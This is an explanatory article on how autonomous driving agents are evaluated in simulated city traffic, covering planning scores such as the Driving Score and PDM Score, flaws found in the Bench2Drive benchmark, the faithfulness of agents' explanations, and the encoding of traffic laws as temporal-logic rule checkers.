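# Evaluating Planning, Norm Compliance and Explanations of Autonomous Agents in Simulated City Driving

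## What is being measured, and why in simulated city driving?

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, like the software of a self-driving car. Researchers test such agents in simulated city traffic to find out whether they plan well, follow the laws and customs of the road, and give their actual reasons for a manoeuvre. The argument for testing all three together goes back to Pat Langley's *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (2019), which describes an imaginary driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and even mounts the pavement, but takes care not to hit another car or lose control on a turn. Afterwards the driver explains that the friend's life seemed to be in danger, so arriving quickly mattered more than courtesy or traffic law.

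Many people would accept the driver's defence of this trip, even though a program that only counted offences would give it a terrible score. Langley wants artificial agents to be able to offer a similar defence. The proposal builds on two simpler abilities. An agent has explainable agency if it "can provide, on request, the reasons for its activities". Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) had already argued for this ability in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, using the example of a passenger who wants to know why a self-driving car took an unfamiliar turn. The second ability, normative agency, involves norms, which are the rules of conduct, whether laws or customs, that a society expects agents to follow. An agent has normative agency if it follows its society's norms "to the extent possible", a qualification that is needed because an agent can sometimes keep one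 norm only by breaking another.

Justified agency combines explanation with norm compliance: the agent follows society's norms and "explains its activities in those terms". Langley's example is the hospital driver, who ran red lights but whose account is almost entirely about norms, including the laws broken, the manners neglected, and the duty to save a life that outranked them. Even the care not to crash served that duty. Langley hypothesizes that an agent able both to explain itself and to follow norms would need no further mechanisms to justify itself, and proposes testing this by experiment.

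City driving suits such an experiment because a single trip mixes the driver's own goals with formal laws, informal customs and moral tenets. Langley thought most computer games less suitable because they emphasise individual players' goals, but considered a simulation of disaster rescue promising too. *Getting SMARTER for Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Alban, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons for testing in simulation: real trials are dangerous and expensive, and nobody can reproduce the same traffic to compare two agents. No one could responsibly stage the hospital trip on a real street, for example.

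### What the simulated city contains

A driving simulator holds a map with lanes, crossings and stop lines. It switches the traffic lights, moves the other road users and logs the episode. Many times a second, it calculates the position of the ego vehicle, the car that the agent under test controls. Langley pointed to an early in-city simulator that Choi and colleagues built in 2007 on the Torque game engine. It had multi-lane roads, signals, buildings, pedestrians and many other vehicles.

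Researchers now have richer platforms. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) presents an open-source simulator of the same name that renders whole towns for the agent's cameras under varying light and weather. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, which starts its scenarios from real traffic recorded over 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The MetaDrive simulator (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021, *MetaDrive*) builds an unlimited number of road maps from standard blocks or imports them from recordings, and gives up photographic realism for speed. CARLA is still being developed, and its September 2025 version added left-hand traffic (MattRoweEAIF, 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*).

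These programs are useful for studying norms because of their logs. CARLA reports the ego vehicle's speed and the limit at its location, the state of the lights, the force of any collision, and how much of the car's footprint overlaps a pavement or an oncoming lane. A researcher can therefore reconstruct an offence exactly, which is seldom possible after a real drive.

The other road users are harder to simulate realistically. In the original CARLA, simple scripts made cars follow their lanes and obey lights and speed limits, while pedestrians wandered around a map that favoured pavements and marked crossings over the open road. When a car struck a pedestrian, the simulator deleted the pedestrian and created another elsewhere. nuPlan offers replayed traffic instead, in which every car repeats the path it took in the recording. That traffic is realistic until the ego vehicle does something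 the recorded driver did not. If it brakes early, the replayed car behind may drive into it, and the log then includes a collision that no real driver would have caused.

Reactive traffic is the remedy, but nuPlan's version is simple. Each simulated car follows the centre line of its lane and adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead, using a standard formula called the Intelligent Driver Model. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react. Karnchanachari and colleagues replayed their recorded movements because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *nuPlan-R* that the formula's cars push through junctions without yielding, and replaced them with cars controlled by a neural network trained on recorded driving. This changed the ranking of the agents under test. On nuPlan's hard scenarios, one hand-written planner had scored about fifteen points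 out of a hundred higher than a learned one, but it scored six points lower than the learned one in the more lifelike traffic. A driving score therefore depends partly on how the surrounding traffic behaves, especially when the test covers customs such as letting someone merge, which need a second party able to respond.

nuPlan also has less obvious gaps. Its recordings exclude night and heavy rain. Its labelling program infers the state of traffic lights from the movement of cars. If cars cross a junction in a given direction, the program marks the light for that direction green, so the data could in principle show a green light where a human driver ran a red. nuPlan's scoring accounts for the person inside the ego vehicle only through a limit on uncomfortable acceleration. To simulate Langley's case, a researcher would have to add the sick friend and decide how the agent learns that the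 friend is dying.

### The agents under test

A driving agent's planner chooses the path and speed of the ego vehicle. In a rule-based planner, engineers write the rules for that choice by hand. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested one in CARLA with five states: following the road, turning left, turning right, going straight over a junction, and stopping for a hazard. To find out why it braked, an engineer can look up which state it was in and what triggered the switch. Other rule-based planners generate several candidate paths, score each with a formula and take the best, so engineers can trace their choices in a similar way.

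A learned planner acquires its behaviour from data. In imitation learning, a neural network trains on recordings of human drivers to reproduce what they did. In reinforcement learning, the network drives by trial and error and receives a numerical reward. In the CARLA experiments, this reward increased with speed and progress towards the goal, and decreased for collision damage and for straying onto the pavement or into the opposite lane. With either method, the decision is spread over many numerical weights, and no state with a readable name explains why the car brakes. In some hybrid planners, hand-written code proposes paths and a network ranks them, while in others hand-written code corrects a network's plan for safety and comfort.

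The newest agents use language again. A driving VLA, or vision-language-action model, reads camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions and headings for the car over the next few seconds. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) gives LINGO-2 and Alpamayo as examples, and notes that such models can also take the route and the car's recent motion as input. The text may be one sentence or a long chain of reasoning. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical line, "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", and observes that it makes two claims: that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre, and that the pedestrian is a cause of the slowing. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025)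 lists interpretability as an advantage of these models, but it also lists aligning their reasoning with their control of the car as an unsolved problem. The advantage seems insecure until that problem is solved.

### Plans and rules

Researchers can test a planner against a recording or let it drive. Open-loop evaluation does the former: the ego vehicle stays on the path that the human driver took, and the planner's proposed trajectory receives a mark for closeness to it. The usual mark is the displacement error (ADE), the average distance in metres between matching points of the two trajectories. If p₁ to p_T are the recorded positions at T moments and q₁ to q_T the planned ones, then

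ADE = (1/T) × (|q₁ − p₁| + … + |q_T − p_T|).

A plan that stays half a metre to the left of the human driver's path has an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.5 metres. That offset doesn't matter on an empty road, but beside a cyclist it may cause a collision. ADE also penalises harmless differences. If a planner waits for a pedestrian whom the human driver passed in front of, it will end up many metres behind the driver's recorded position.

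In closed-loop evaluation, the agent drives step by step in a simulator that reacts to it, so its errors affect the situations it faces next. If a planner steers a little too far to the right in open loop, the error never grows, because each new decision starts from where the human driver was. In closed loop, the car drifts, the next decision starts from the wrong place, and a few seconds later the car may be on the kerb. Imitation learners are especially prone to this, because each small error carries them further from the situations in their training data. The hospital trip makes sense only in closed loop, because recordings don't show what would happen once the driver leaves the lawful path.

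Good planning is separate from good conduct. The 2017 CARLA experiments let agents ignore speed limits and traffic lights, and counted an episode as a success if the car reached its destination in time. An agent could therefore succeed while driving in a way that would lose a human driver their licence.

Conduct is governed by both written laws and unwritten social conventions. Stopping at a red light is a law, while not cutting in front of another car and moving over to let a faster one pass are conventions. A simulator can usually check compliance with a law by comparing two numbers, such as the car's speed and the posted limit. Conventions are not recorded on the map, and a convention may hold in only one city. Karnchanachari and colleagues recorded local patterns of precedence for left turns in Pittsburgh and habitual double parking in Boston. An agent that imitates local drivers may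 learn to double-park as well as to be courteous.

### Reasons

Evaluating explanations requires distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) does. A plausible explanation convinces its audience, while a faithful one states what actually produced the decision. Suppose a car slows near a crossing and the agent reports that it was yielding to a pedestrian. If a pedestrian is in view, any passenger will find this plausible, but the report is unfaithful if the car slowed because the vehicle ahead did. Explanations are most likely to be plausible but unfaithful when a separate component writes them after training on explanations written by people, because such training rewards explanations that sound right.

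A counterfactual test can expose the difference. The experimenter changes one supposed cause, holds the rest fixed, and sees whether the decision changes. In the example, the experimenter erases the pedestrian from the camera images and runs the model again. If the car slows exactly as before, the pedestrian was probably not the reason, unless a second cause such as a red light would have stopped the car anyway. Manalu and colleagues edit images in this way, and in a separate test they rewrite the model's text to see whether the trajectory changes accordingly. Simulation makes the method easy to apply because a program can rerun an episode with one car missing. Gyevnar, Wang and Lucas (2023) use such simulated alternatives to identify the causes of a driving agent's decisions.

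Langley sets a strict standard for explanations. The agent must give genuine insight into why it acted, and a plausible rationalisation after the event does not count. To meet this standard, the agent has to record which options it considered and how it valued them, both while planning and while driving. It must store that record so that it can later retrieve the part relevant to a question, and it must answer in terms the questioner understands, with no more detail than needed. Langley concludes that the decisions themselves must be transparent, and that "opaque policies induced from large training sets will not suffice". Most learned planners therefore fail this standard, whatever explanations they give.

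Other researchers have less demanding criteria for explanations. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, treats transparency and explanation after the fact as competing notions of what makes a model interpretable. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) reports the argument that an interpretation should convey useful information, and can do so without shedding light on the model's inner workings. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, judge explanations by whether they help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. For example, a passenger learns something useful from being told that the car would have kept going if the crossing had been empty, even if the explanation doesn't describe the network's inner workings.

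How useful this concession is depends on what the explanation is for. It may be enough to reassure a passenger. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Langley has such uses in mind, including self-driving cars that defend themselves in civil suits. Even the passenger's explanation helps only if the car would in fact have kept going, so the lenient view also requires testing whether explanations are true.

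*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) tries to give a driving VLA genuine reasons to learn from. A rule-based planner drives, a program turns the record of its constraints, candidate paths and safety checks into text, and the VLA trains on the text and the trajectory together. The reasons are true of the planner, but training alone cannot show whether they are also true of the network that learned to reproduce them. A counterfactual test can, without requiring anyone to read the network's weights. One can therefore insist on genuine reasons, as Langley does, and still test an opaque agent.

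## How is the quality of a driving plan scored?

Researchers can score an agent's driving without knowing its reasons, and most now use one of two benchmarks. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a closed-loop test in which the agent drives short routes in CARLA and receives a Driving Score. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that takes less computation and needs no reactive simulator. The agent looks at a real recorded scene, commits to a plan for the next four seconds, and receives a PDM Score. Both scores combine safety with progress and apply multiplicative penalties for serious mistakes, but the planner that does better on one score sometimes does worse on the other.

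### The Driving Score

Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 situations, such as a parked car pulling out or a cyclist crossing from behind an obstacle. On each route, the agent earns the percentage of the distance it completes, multiplied by a factor for every infraction. The Driving Score is the average over all n routes:

Driving Score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (RCᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …)

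Here RCᵢ is the percentage of route i that the agent completed, and pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on are the factors for its infractions on that route. Jia and colleagues took the factors from CARLA's official competition.

| Event | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | × 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | × 0.60 |
| Collision with another object | × 0.65 |
| Running a red light | × 0.70 |
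| Not giving way to an emergency vehicle | × 0.70 |
| Not getting through a situation within four minutes | × 0.70 |
| Driving too slowly for the surrounding traffic | × 0.70 |
| Driving off the road | That distance does not count as completed |
| Straying over 30 metres from the route, standing still for three minutes, or exceeding the time limit | The run ends |

An agent that completes 90% of a route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 37.8. A car that drives 40% of the route without an infraction and then stops for good scores 40. That ordering is reasonable if the collision injured someone, but less so if the second car has stranded its passenger in the middle of a junction. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy penalties encourage over-cautious driving. Langley's hospital driver would score lower than either car, because running three red lights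 reduces the score for an otherwise complete route to 34.3, and the stretch on the pavement would not count towards completion. The speeding would not lower the score, since the table has no entry for it. In general, the score is only weakly linked to whether a driver obeys signs.

Because the penalty factors multiply, scores tend to fall on longer routes, where an agent has more chances to commit offences. In an example from Jia and colleagues, three runs each cover 90% of a route with no, one and two red-light offences, and score 90, 63 and 44.1 respectively. CARLA's official routes were seven to ten kilometres long, and entrants incurred so many penalties that they all scored below 10 out of 100, which made it hard to tell them apart. Short routes solve that problem and show which situation the agent failed in, but they can't show whether it could drive in traffic for ten minutes without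 failing.

Bench2Drive also reports a Success Rate, the share of routes the agent finishes in time without an infraction. It is easier to interpret than the Driving Score but cruder, because scraping a traffic cone fails the route just as hitting a pedestrian does.

Published Driving Scores are not always comparable. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two scoring protocols. CARLA's version multiplies the score by 0.70 each time the car is too slow, while the version that most Bench2Drive papers use measures slowness in a separate Efficiency figure and relaxes the time limit. A planner called Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under CARLA's version and 73.86 under the other. The choice of protocol can also reverse the ranking in the example above. If the car that stopped at 40% had been crawling beforehand, CARLA's version would reduce its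 score to 28, below that of the car that crashed. Papers report at least three scores for UniAD, a well-known learned planner from 2023: 37.72 in the original Bench2Drive paper, 45.81 in most later comparisons, and 38.69 in *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026).

### Why displacement error misleads

Running a simulator for hours takes a lot of computation, so researchers want a score they can compute from recordings. For years they usually chose displacement error. This measure treats harmless and dangerous deviations alike, and it is a weak test because most recorded driving is uneventful. In nuScenes, a dataset used to compare many planners, about 75% of the scenes only require driving straight on. AD-MLP is a small network that cannot detect pedestrians, because it receives the car's own past motion but no camera images. Its displacement errors on nuScenes were still as low as the best planners'.

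Jia and colleagues tested the same network on their more varied clips. Its average error rose to 3.64 metres, and in closed loop it scored 9.14 and completed no route successfully. A very large error is therefore a useful sign that a network has failed to learn from its data. However, the measure is not useful for comparing competent planners. UniAD had an error of 0.73 metres and a Driving Score of 37.72, while VAD had a larger error of 0.91 metres but a slightly higher score of 39.42.

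### The PDM Score

Dauner and colleagues kept the recordings but changed the question. Instead of measuring how far a plan lies from the human driver's path, NAVSIM computes what would happen if the car carried it out. A simple model of the vehicle follows the plan for four seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, on a map seen from above. All other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the agent gets no chance to revise its plan. The score takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that already used such a formula to choose among its own candidate paths:

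PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. Some collisions don't count, for example those that happen while the car is standing still, because a replayed vehicle cannot brake for it.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road surface.
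- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely have covered.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if at any moment the car would soon hit another road user by holding its speed and heading.
- C (comfort) checks acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, against fixed limits.

A smooth plan that stays on the road, hits nothing and covers 80% of the safe distance scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.92. If it follows the car ahead too closely, the TTC term drops to 0 and the score to 0.50. If it hits a cyclist, the score is 0 however good the rest of the plan is.

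Uneventful scenes would have made this score misleading too. On unfiltered recordings, a policy that held the car's speed and heading constant scored 79%, while the human drivers scored 91%. Dauner and colleagues therefore removed scenes in which this policy scored above 80%. They also removed scenes in which the human scored below 80%, which often contained labelling errors. On the remaining scenes, the constant policy scored 22% and the humans 95%.

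The original formula has no term for traffic lights, so a plan that runs a red light and meets nobody can receive full marks. The extended version fills this gap. As Wang and colleagues set it out,

Extended PDM Score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

DDC detects driving against the direction of traffic, TLC detects running a red light, and LK detects poor lane keeping. Two checks, HC and EC, replace the single comfort check.

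The extended score also waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule in that scene. This is sensible when the human crossed into the oncoming lane to get round a parked lorry, since a planner that did the same would otherwise score 0. But the waiver also applies when the human ran a red light out of impatience. Unlike a score for human-likeness, it gives no credit for resembling the driver. However, it excuses offences because one driver committed them, without considering the driver's reason, which Langley's justified agency would require.

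In both versions the multiplied terms affect the score most, so a planner can gain more by avoiding collisions than it loses by driving slowly. For example, in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) gave an existing planner a module that rates candidate speeds by collision risk, and its extended score rose from 31.9 to 38.0. In scenes that begin from a disturbed position, the collision term improved from 79.9 to 90.3 while progress fell from 89.6 to 78.8.

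### Does a good plan on paper mean good driving?

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues collected published results for planners tested both ways. They compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is +1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. They report a correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and Driving Score across seven methods. Lower error is better, so the correlation would be −1 if displacement error predicted the Driving Score ranking perfectly. With so few methods, −0.36 could easily arise by chance. They report a correlation of 0.90 between PDM Score and Driving Score across eight methods.

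The evidence against displacement error is even weaker than it looks. The seven pairs of values that Wang and colleagues print give a correlation of about −0.14 between displacement error and driving performance, using the standard formula. Without one method, TCP, the correlation becomes positive, meaning that planners with larger errors tend to drive better. Seven methods are too few to establish even the sign of the correlation, but they do show that nobody should use displacement error to choose between good planners.

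The value of 0.90 is more reliable, but the usual approximation for eight pairs still gives a range of about 0.55 to 0.98. Wang and colleagues also correlated the separate terms with the Driving Score, and found 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. These figures don't show that progress matters more than safety, because the eight planners' collision terms all lie between 97.8 and 99.5, which is too little variation for a meaningful comparison. The uncertainty is also large enough that the true order of the four correlations could be different.

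SafeDrive, the most cautious planner in the sample, shows how hard such data are to explain. It scored best on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and ranked third by PDM Score but only fifth by Driving Score. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to its slowness, which lowers its score little in NAVSIM but is penalized repeatedly in closed loop. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both overtook it in closed loop, and the Driving Scores in this comparison follow the protocol that leaves out the penalty for slowness. SafeDrive may fail in some other way once its errors affect the situations it faces next. Wang and colleagues suggest one general mechanism of this kind, in which a car that is slightly slow misses a green light, waits through the red phase, and eventually runs out of time.

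Published results are also limited as evidence because Driving Scores vary by about five points between runs of the same model, and most papers report a single run. Each benchmark supplies its own training data, so the results compare designs rather than individual trained agents. The planners also differ in cameras, size and much else, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that raising a planner's progress would improve its driving. The sample supports using the PDM Score to weed out weak designs before a resource-intensive closed-loop test, but not to decide which of two neighbours in the ranking is better.

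Dauner and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison in 2024. They ran a large set of planners on 396 scenes in nuPlan's simulator, so that each planner produced both an open-loop and a closed-loop result. Again, the PDM Score predicted the closed-loop score better than displacement did. However, part of this agreement arises because the PDM Score and nuPlan's closed-loop score use nearly the same terms.

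### Faults in the closed-loop test

All these comparisons use the closed-loop score as the ground truth that a less compute-intensive score should predict. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, October 2026) audited Bench2Drive itself and found faults in how it measures comfort and how it steers the car.

Bench2Drive's comfort score divides each drive into one-second segments and measures the share in which acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits. The limits came from nuPlan, but the adapted code contained several mistakes. CARLA logs 20 frames a second, but the code used 10, which doubled every jerk value. The code also compared degrees with limits in radians, which differ by a factor of about 57, and used the rate of turning instead of the change in that rate. As a result, a moving car almost always counted as uncomfortable, while a stationary car passed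 every check and gained another comfortable segment each second.

Across eight models, the comfort score correlated with time spent stationary at r = 0.97. UniAD and VAD, which stood still almost half the time, had the highest comfort scores and the lowest Driving Scores. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) had reported the same effect in June. In its comparison, the planner with the highest comfort score succeeded on only 7% of routes.

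Correcting the code reduced the correlation only to 0.66, because a stuck car still gained from every second that passed. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 equal stretches of road and scored the comfort of each, so that standing still earns nothing. This lowered the correlation to 0.06. Models that drove well had seemed to give rougher rides under the old score, but with the new score, and after accounting for speed, the eight models show no sign of a conflict between driving well and driving smoothly.

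The steering fault affects the Driving Score itself. Most planners output a trajectory, which a separate controller turns into steering. Bench2Drive's default controller calculates one steering angle towards a point about four metres along the planner's trajectory and another towards the next target point on the route. It uses the route's angle whenever that is smaller, or when the car is far off course. The designers meant this to steady the car on straight roads, but in some scenarios the controller overrode the planner in more than half of all frames. The controller then corrects drift that the planner did not correct itself, and it may replace a sharp turn planned to avoid an obstacle with a gentle one.

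Aghajanzadeh and colleagues turned this override off and reran UniAD and VAD, two of the most cited planners in the field, on a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive. UniAD's Driving Score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and it no longer completed any route successfully. VAD's score hardly changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. They also ran a car that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the route's target points. It scored 48.57 and succeeded on two of the ten routes. With the override on, both planners had scored less than five points higher than this car.

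A related fault was the distance to the target points that mark where a planner should go. In the training data, the target was typically about five metres ahead. In the test, UniAD's targets were typically 65 metres ahead, a kind of input it had not been trained on. Restoring the training distance raised VAD's score by about seven points to 59.32 and UniAD's by about six to 26.06.

With only ten routes, a gap of five points is no larger than the variation between runs. UniAD's drop of 34 points is too large to dismiss that way, but its drop on the full benchmark is smaller. With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.58 and VAD 46.18 on all 220 routes, whereas most comparisons list them at 45.81 and 42.35. UniAD therefore loses about eight points and falls behind VAD. The override affects only planners that use the default controller. Of the eight models in the audit, only UniAD and VAD did,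 and the scores of the current leaders do not depend on the override.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues propose three simple remedies: a controller that never overrides the planner's steering, target points spaced as they were in training, and comfort measured by distance. For results already published with the default controller, they recommend adding the score without the override. Researchers can compute the new comfort score from the log of a drive alone, without rerunning old simulations.

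Even without such faults, a Driving Score measures more than planning. *Bench2Drive-Plan* gave several planners exact positions for every object, so that they didn't have to recognise anything in camera images. Diffusion Planner scored 37.80 when its input described whole lanes and 58.78 when the input covered only the part of each lane near the car, although its planning method was the same. Another planner, PLUTO, gained only about three points from exact positions, scoring 64.74 with them and 61.37 with features that a network extracted from camera images.

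### The other drivers

The behaviour of the surrounding traffic can also determine which planner scores best, as Peng and colleagues showed by replacing nuPlan's formula-driven cars. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), mainly from Bosch and the University of Freiburg, studied this systematically in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, runs the same planner against eight kinds of traffic, including the Intelligent Driver Model, replayed recordings, a network that imitates human drivers, and networks with an aggressive, normal or cautious style.

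BehaviorBench mainly studies self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which one network controls every car in the scene and so only ever meets copies of itself. A fast new simulator makes this training practical at a very large scale. BehaviorBench scores a drive 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, the score is a weighted sum of alignment with the lane (0.5), keeping to its centre (0.3) and comfort (0.2). The table gives average scores out of 100 on a thousand highly interactive scenes.

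| Planner | Self-play traffic | Intelligent Driver Model | Replayed recordings | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play network | 59.5 | 45.1 | 37.1 | 40.1 |
| Rule-based planner (PDM) | 29.2 | 24.1 | 20.7 | 8.4 |
| Imitation of human drivers (SMART) | 33.8 | 28.1 | 38.3 | 10.0 |
| Hybrid of PDM and self-play | 74.0 | 57.1 | 52.4 | 39.1 |

The scores alone are weak evidence for Distelzweig and colleagues' conclusion that self-play networks overfit to the traffic they train against, learning the habits of their own copies and coping badly with other drivers. Self-play traffic seems to be easier for planners in general. The self-play network lost 14 points when it moved from its own traffic to the Intelligent Driver Model, but the rule-based planner, which had never trained against either, also lost about a sixth of its score.

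The collision records are more convincing. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the network at intervals during training, up to a hundred billion steps. It caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times as high against the Intelligent Driver Model and did not fall steadily with more training, so more training of the same kind is unlikely to help. GigaFlow avoids the problem by varying the rewards of the simulated drivers, so that the network is exposed to many driving styles, but this took ten days of training and 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. The hybrid in the table is a less demanding solution. It follows the rule-based planner and switches to the network only when every rule-based option would crash, leave the road or make no progress.

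Despite overfitting, the self-play network had the best score in these scenes of any planner other than the hybrid against seven of the eight kinds of traffic. On a popular set of nuPlan scenes, however, it scored 67, while the rule-based planner scored 92. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that those scenes are too easy, because a planner can nearly solve them by following the lane and checking for collisions. In the harder scenes, the rule-based planner had its worst results in polite traffic, because it cannot change lanes and gets stuck behind cars that keep yielding. BehaviorBench does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs, so it measures negotiation between drivers much better than obedience to traffic law.

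### Current scores

Scores on Bench2Drive have risen quickly. In 2024, the best planner that Jia and colleagues tested scored 42.91. In October 2026, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues listed TFv6, which combines cameras with a laser scanner, at 94.70 with a Success Rate of 82.1%. The audit's team reran it and obtained 94.47 and 85.9%. TFv6 learned by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the exact state of the simulation and scored 96.59 in the same audit. Top scores therefore have little room left to rise. Version 0.0.4 of the benchmark has new routes, so its scores are not directly comparable with older ones, and *AgentMoT* (2026) reports results for the old and new versions separately.

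Long routes remain much harder. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several agents on Bench2Drive and on Longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark of long drives. The BLUE agent is a driving VLA that decides at each moment whether to write text before it acts.

| Agent | Driving Score on Bench2Drive | Success Rate on Bench2Drive | Driving Score on Longest6 v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLUE | 90.6 | 76.2% | 36 |
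| CriticVLA | 88.0 | 73.3% | 34 |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 69.1% | 7 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 67.3% | 22 |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 67.3% | 23 |

HiP-AD beats SimLingo and TransFuser++ on short routes but falls far behind both on long ones. Multiplying the penalties explains why all the scores drop on longer routes, which give more opportunities for infractions, but it doesn't explain why the ranking changes. BLUE and CriticVLA have similar total scores, but BLUE completed more of the distance (84% against 66%) and lost more of its score to infractions. According to *CLEAR* (2026), earlier methods had no fully successful routes on Longest6 v2, and further training by reinforcement learning improved driving VLAs there on every measure.

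Another limitation of Bench2Drive is that agents train on the same kinds of situation they meet in the test. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of routes to measure how much this helps. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, and the only difference is that one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a lorry parked at an odd angle. On the routes with something new, the Success Rates of seven learned agents fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. SimLingo, the best camera-based agent on the familiar routes, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%.

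Some of the failures were basic. When vehicles or hay bales blocked the whole road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive on at full speed. When a wall stood across the road, usually printed with a life-size picture of a road, all the agents that had been nearly perfect on the matching routes failed. One of these, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so perception errors can't fully explain the failures. *AutoAgent0* (2026) explains that a car that stands still until time runs out also fails the route and receives the usual factor of 0.70.

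At the benchmark's release in April 2026, the best learned agent on the unfamiliar routes was TransFuser++, with a Driving Score of 75.4 and a Success Rate of 61.1%. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's data scored 94.0 and 95.3% on these measures, which shows that the routes are solvable. In August, *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reported a ten-point gain over SimLingo on an average of the two measures, mostly in situations that call for unfamiliar behaviour. In November, *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reported that adding a supervising layer to BridgeDrive raised its Driving Score from 81.9 to 88.9 and its Success Rate from 75% to 94%. On the matching familiar routes, the layer raised BridgeDrive's Success Rate from 95% to 99%, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar routes narrowed from 20 percentage points to five.

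## How does a simulator detect a broken traffic law, and how do agents fare?

The Driving Score penalises only a few offences, and speeding is not one of them. To test whether an agent obeys traffic law more broadly, researchers write a rule checker for each law, a program that reads the log of a drive and reports whether the ego vehicle broke that law. Defining a violation precisely is harder than programming the checker. German law requires drivers to stop at a stop sign, but a checker also needs exact values for how close to the line the vehicle must stop and for how long.

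### From legal text to rule checker

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, set out a four-step procedure and applied it to German motorways. They first collect the legal sources for a rule, including the German traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. Next they restate the rule in precise everyday language, so that a lawyer can check it before they formalize it. They then define predicates, statements that a program can evaluate as true or false at each moment of the log. Finally they combine the predicates into a formula of temporal logic, a notation for claims about what holds always, at some time, or before something else. A program called a monitor checks the log against the formula.

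The speed limit shows how much the second step can add. In the restated rule, a car must keep to four limits at once: the posted limit, the speed at which it could still stop within the distance it can see, the maximum for its type of vehicle, and the speed from which it could slow gently to a lower limit ahead. The predicate for the posted limit is true if

speed ≤ the lowest limit among all the lanes the car occupies.

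A car that straddles a 60 km/h lane and an 80 km/h lane must therefore keep to 60. The full formula is G(posted ∧ sight ∧ type ∧ braking), where ∧ means "and" and G, for "globally", means that the expression in parentheses must be true at every moment. If the car exceeds any of the four limits, even for a moment, the formula is false.

A stop sign needs a formula with a memory, because the offence depends on what the car did before it crossed the line. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, use metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators. Their rule has this form:

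G( passing the stop line ∧ at a stop sign ∧ no working traffic light ⇒ O( G[0, 3 s]( line in front ∧ standstill ) ) )

The arrow means "implies", and O means "at least once before now". Whenever the car crosses the line at a stop sign, it must already have stood still for three seconds with the line in front of it. "In front" means less than one metre ahead, and "standstill" means a speed of at most 0.1 metres per second.

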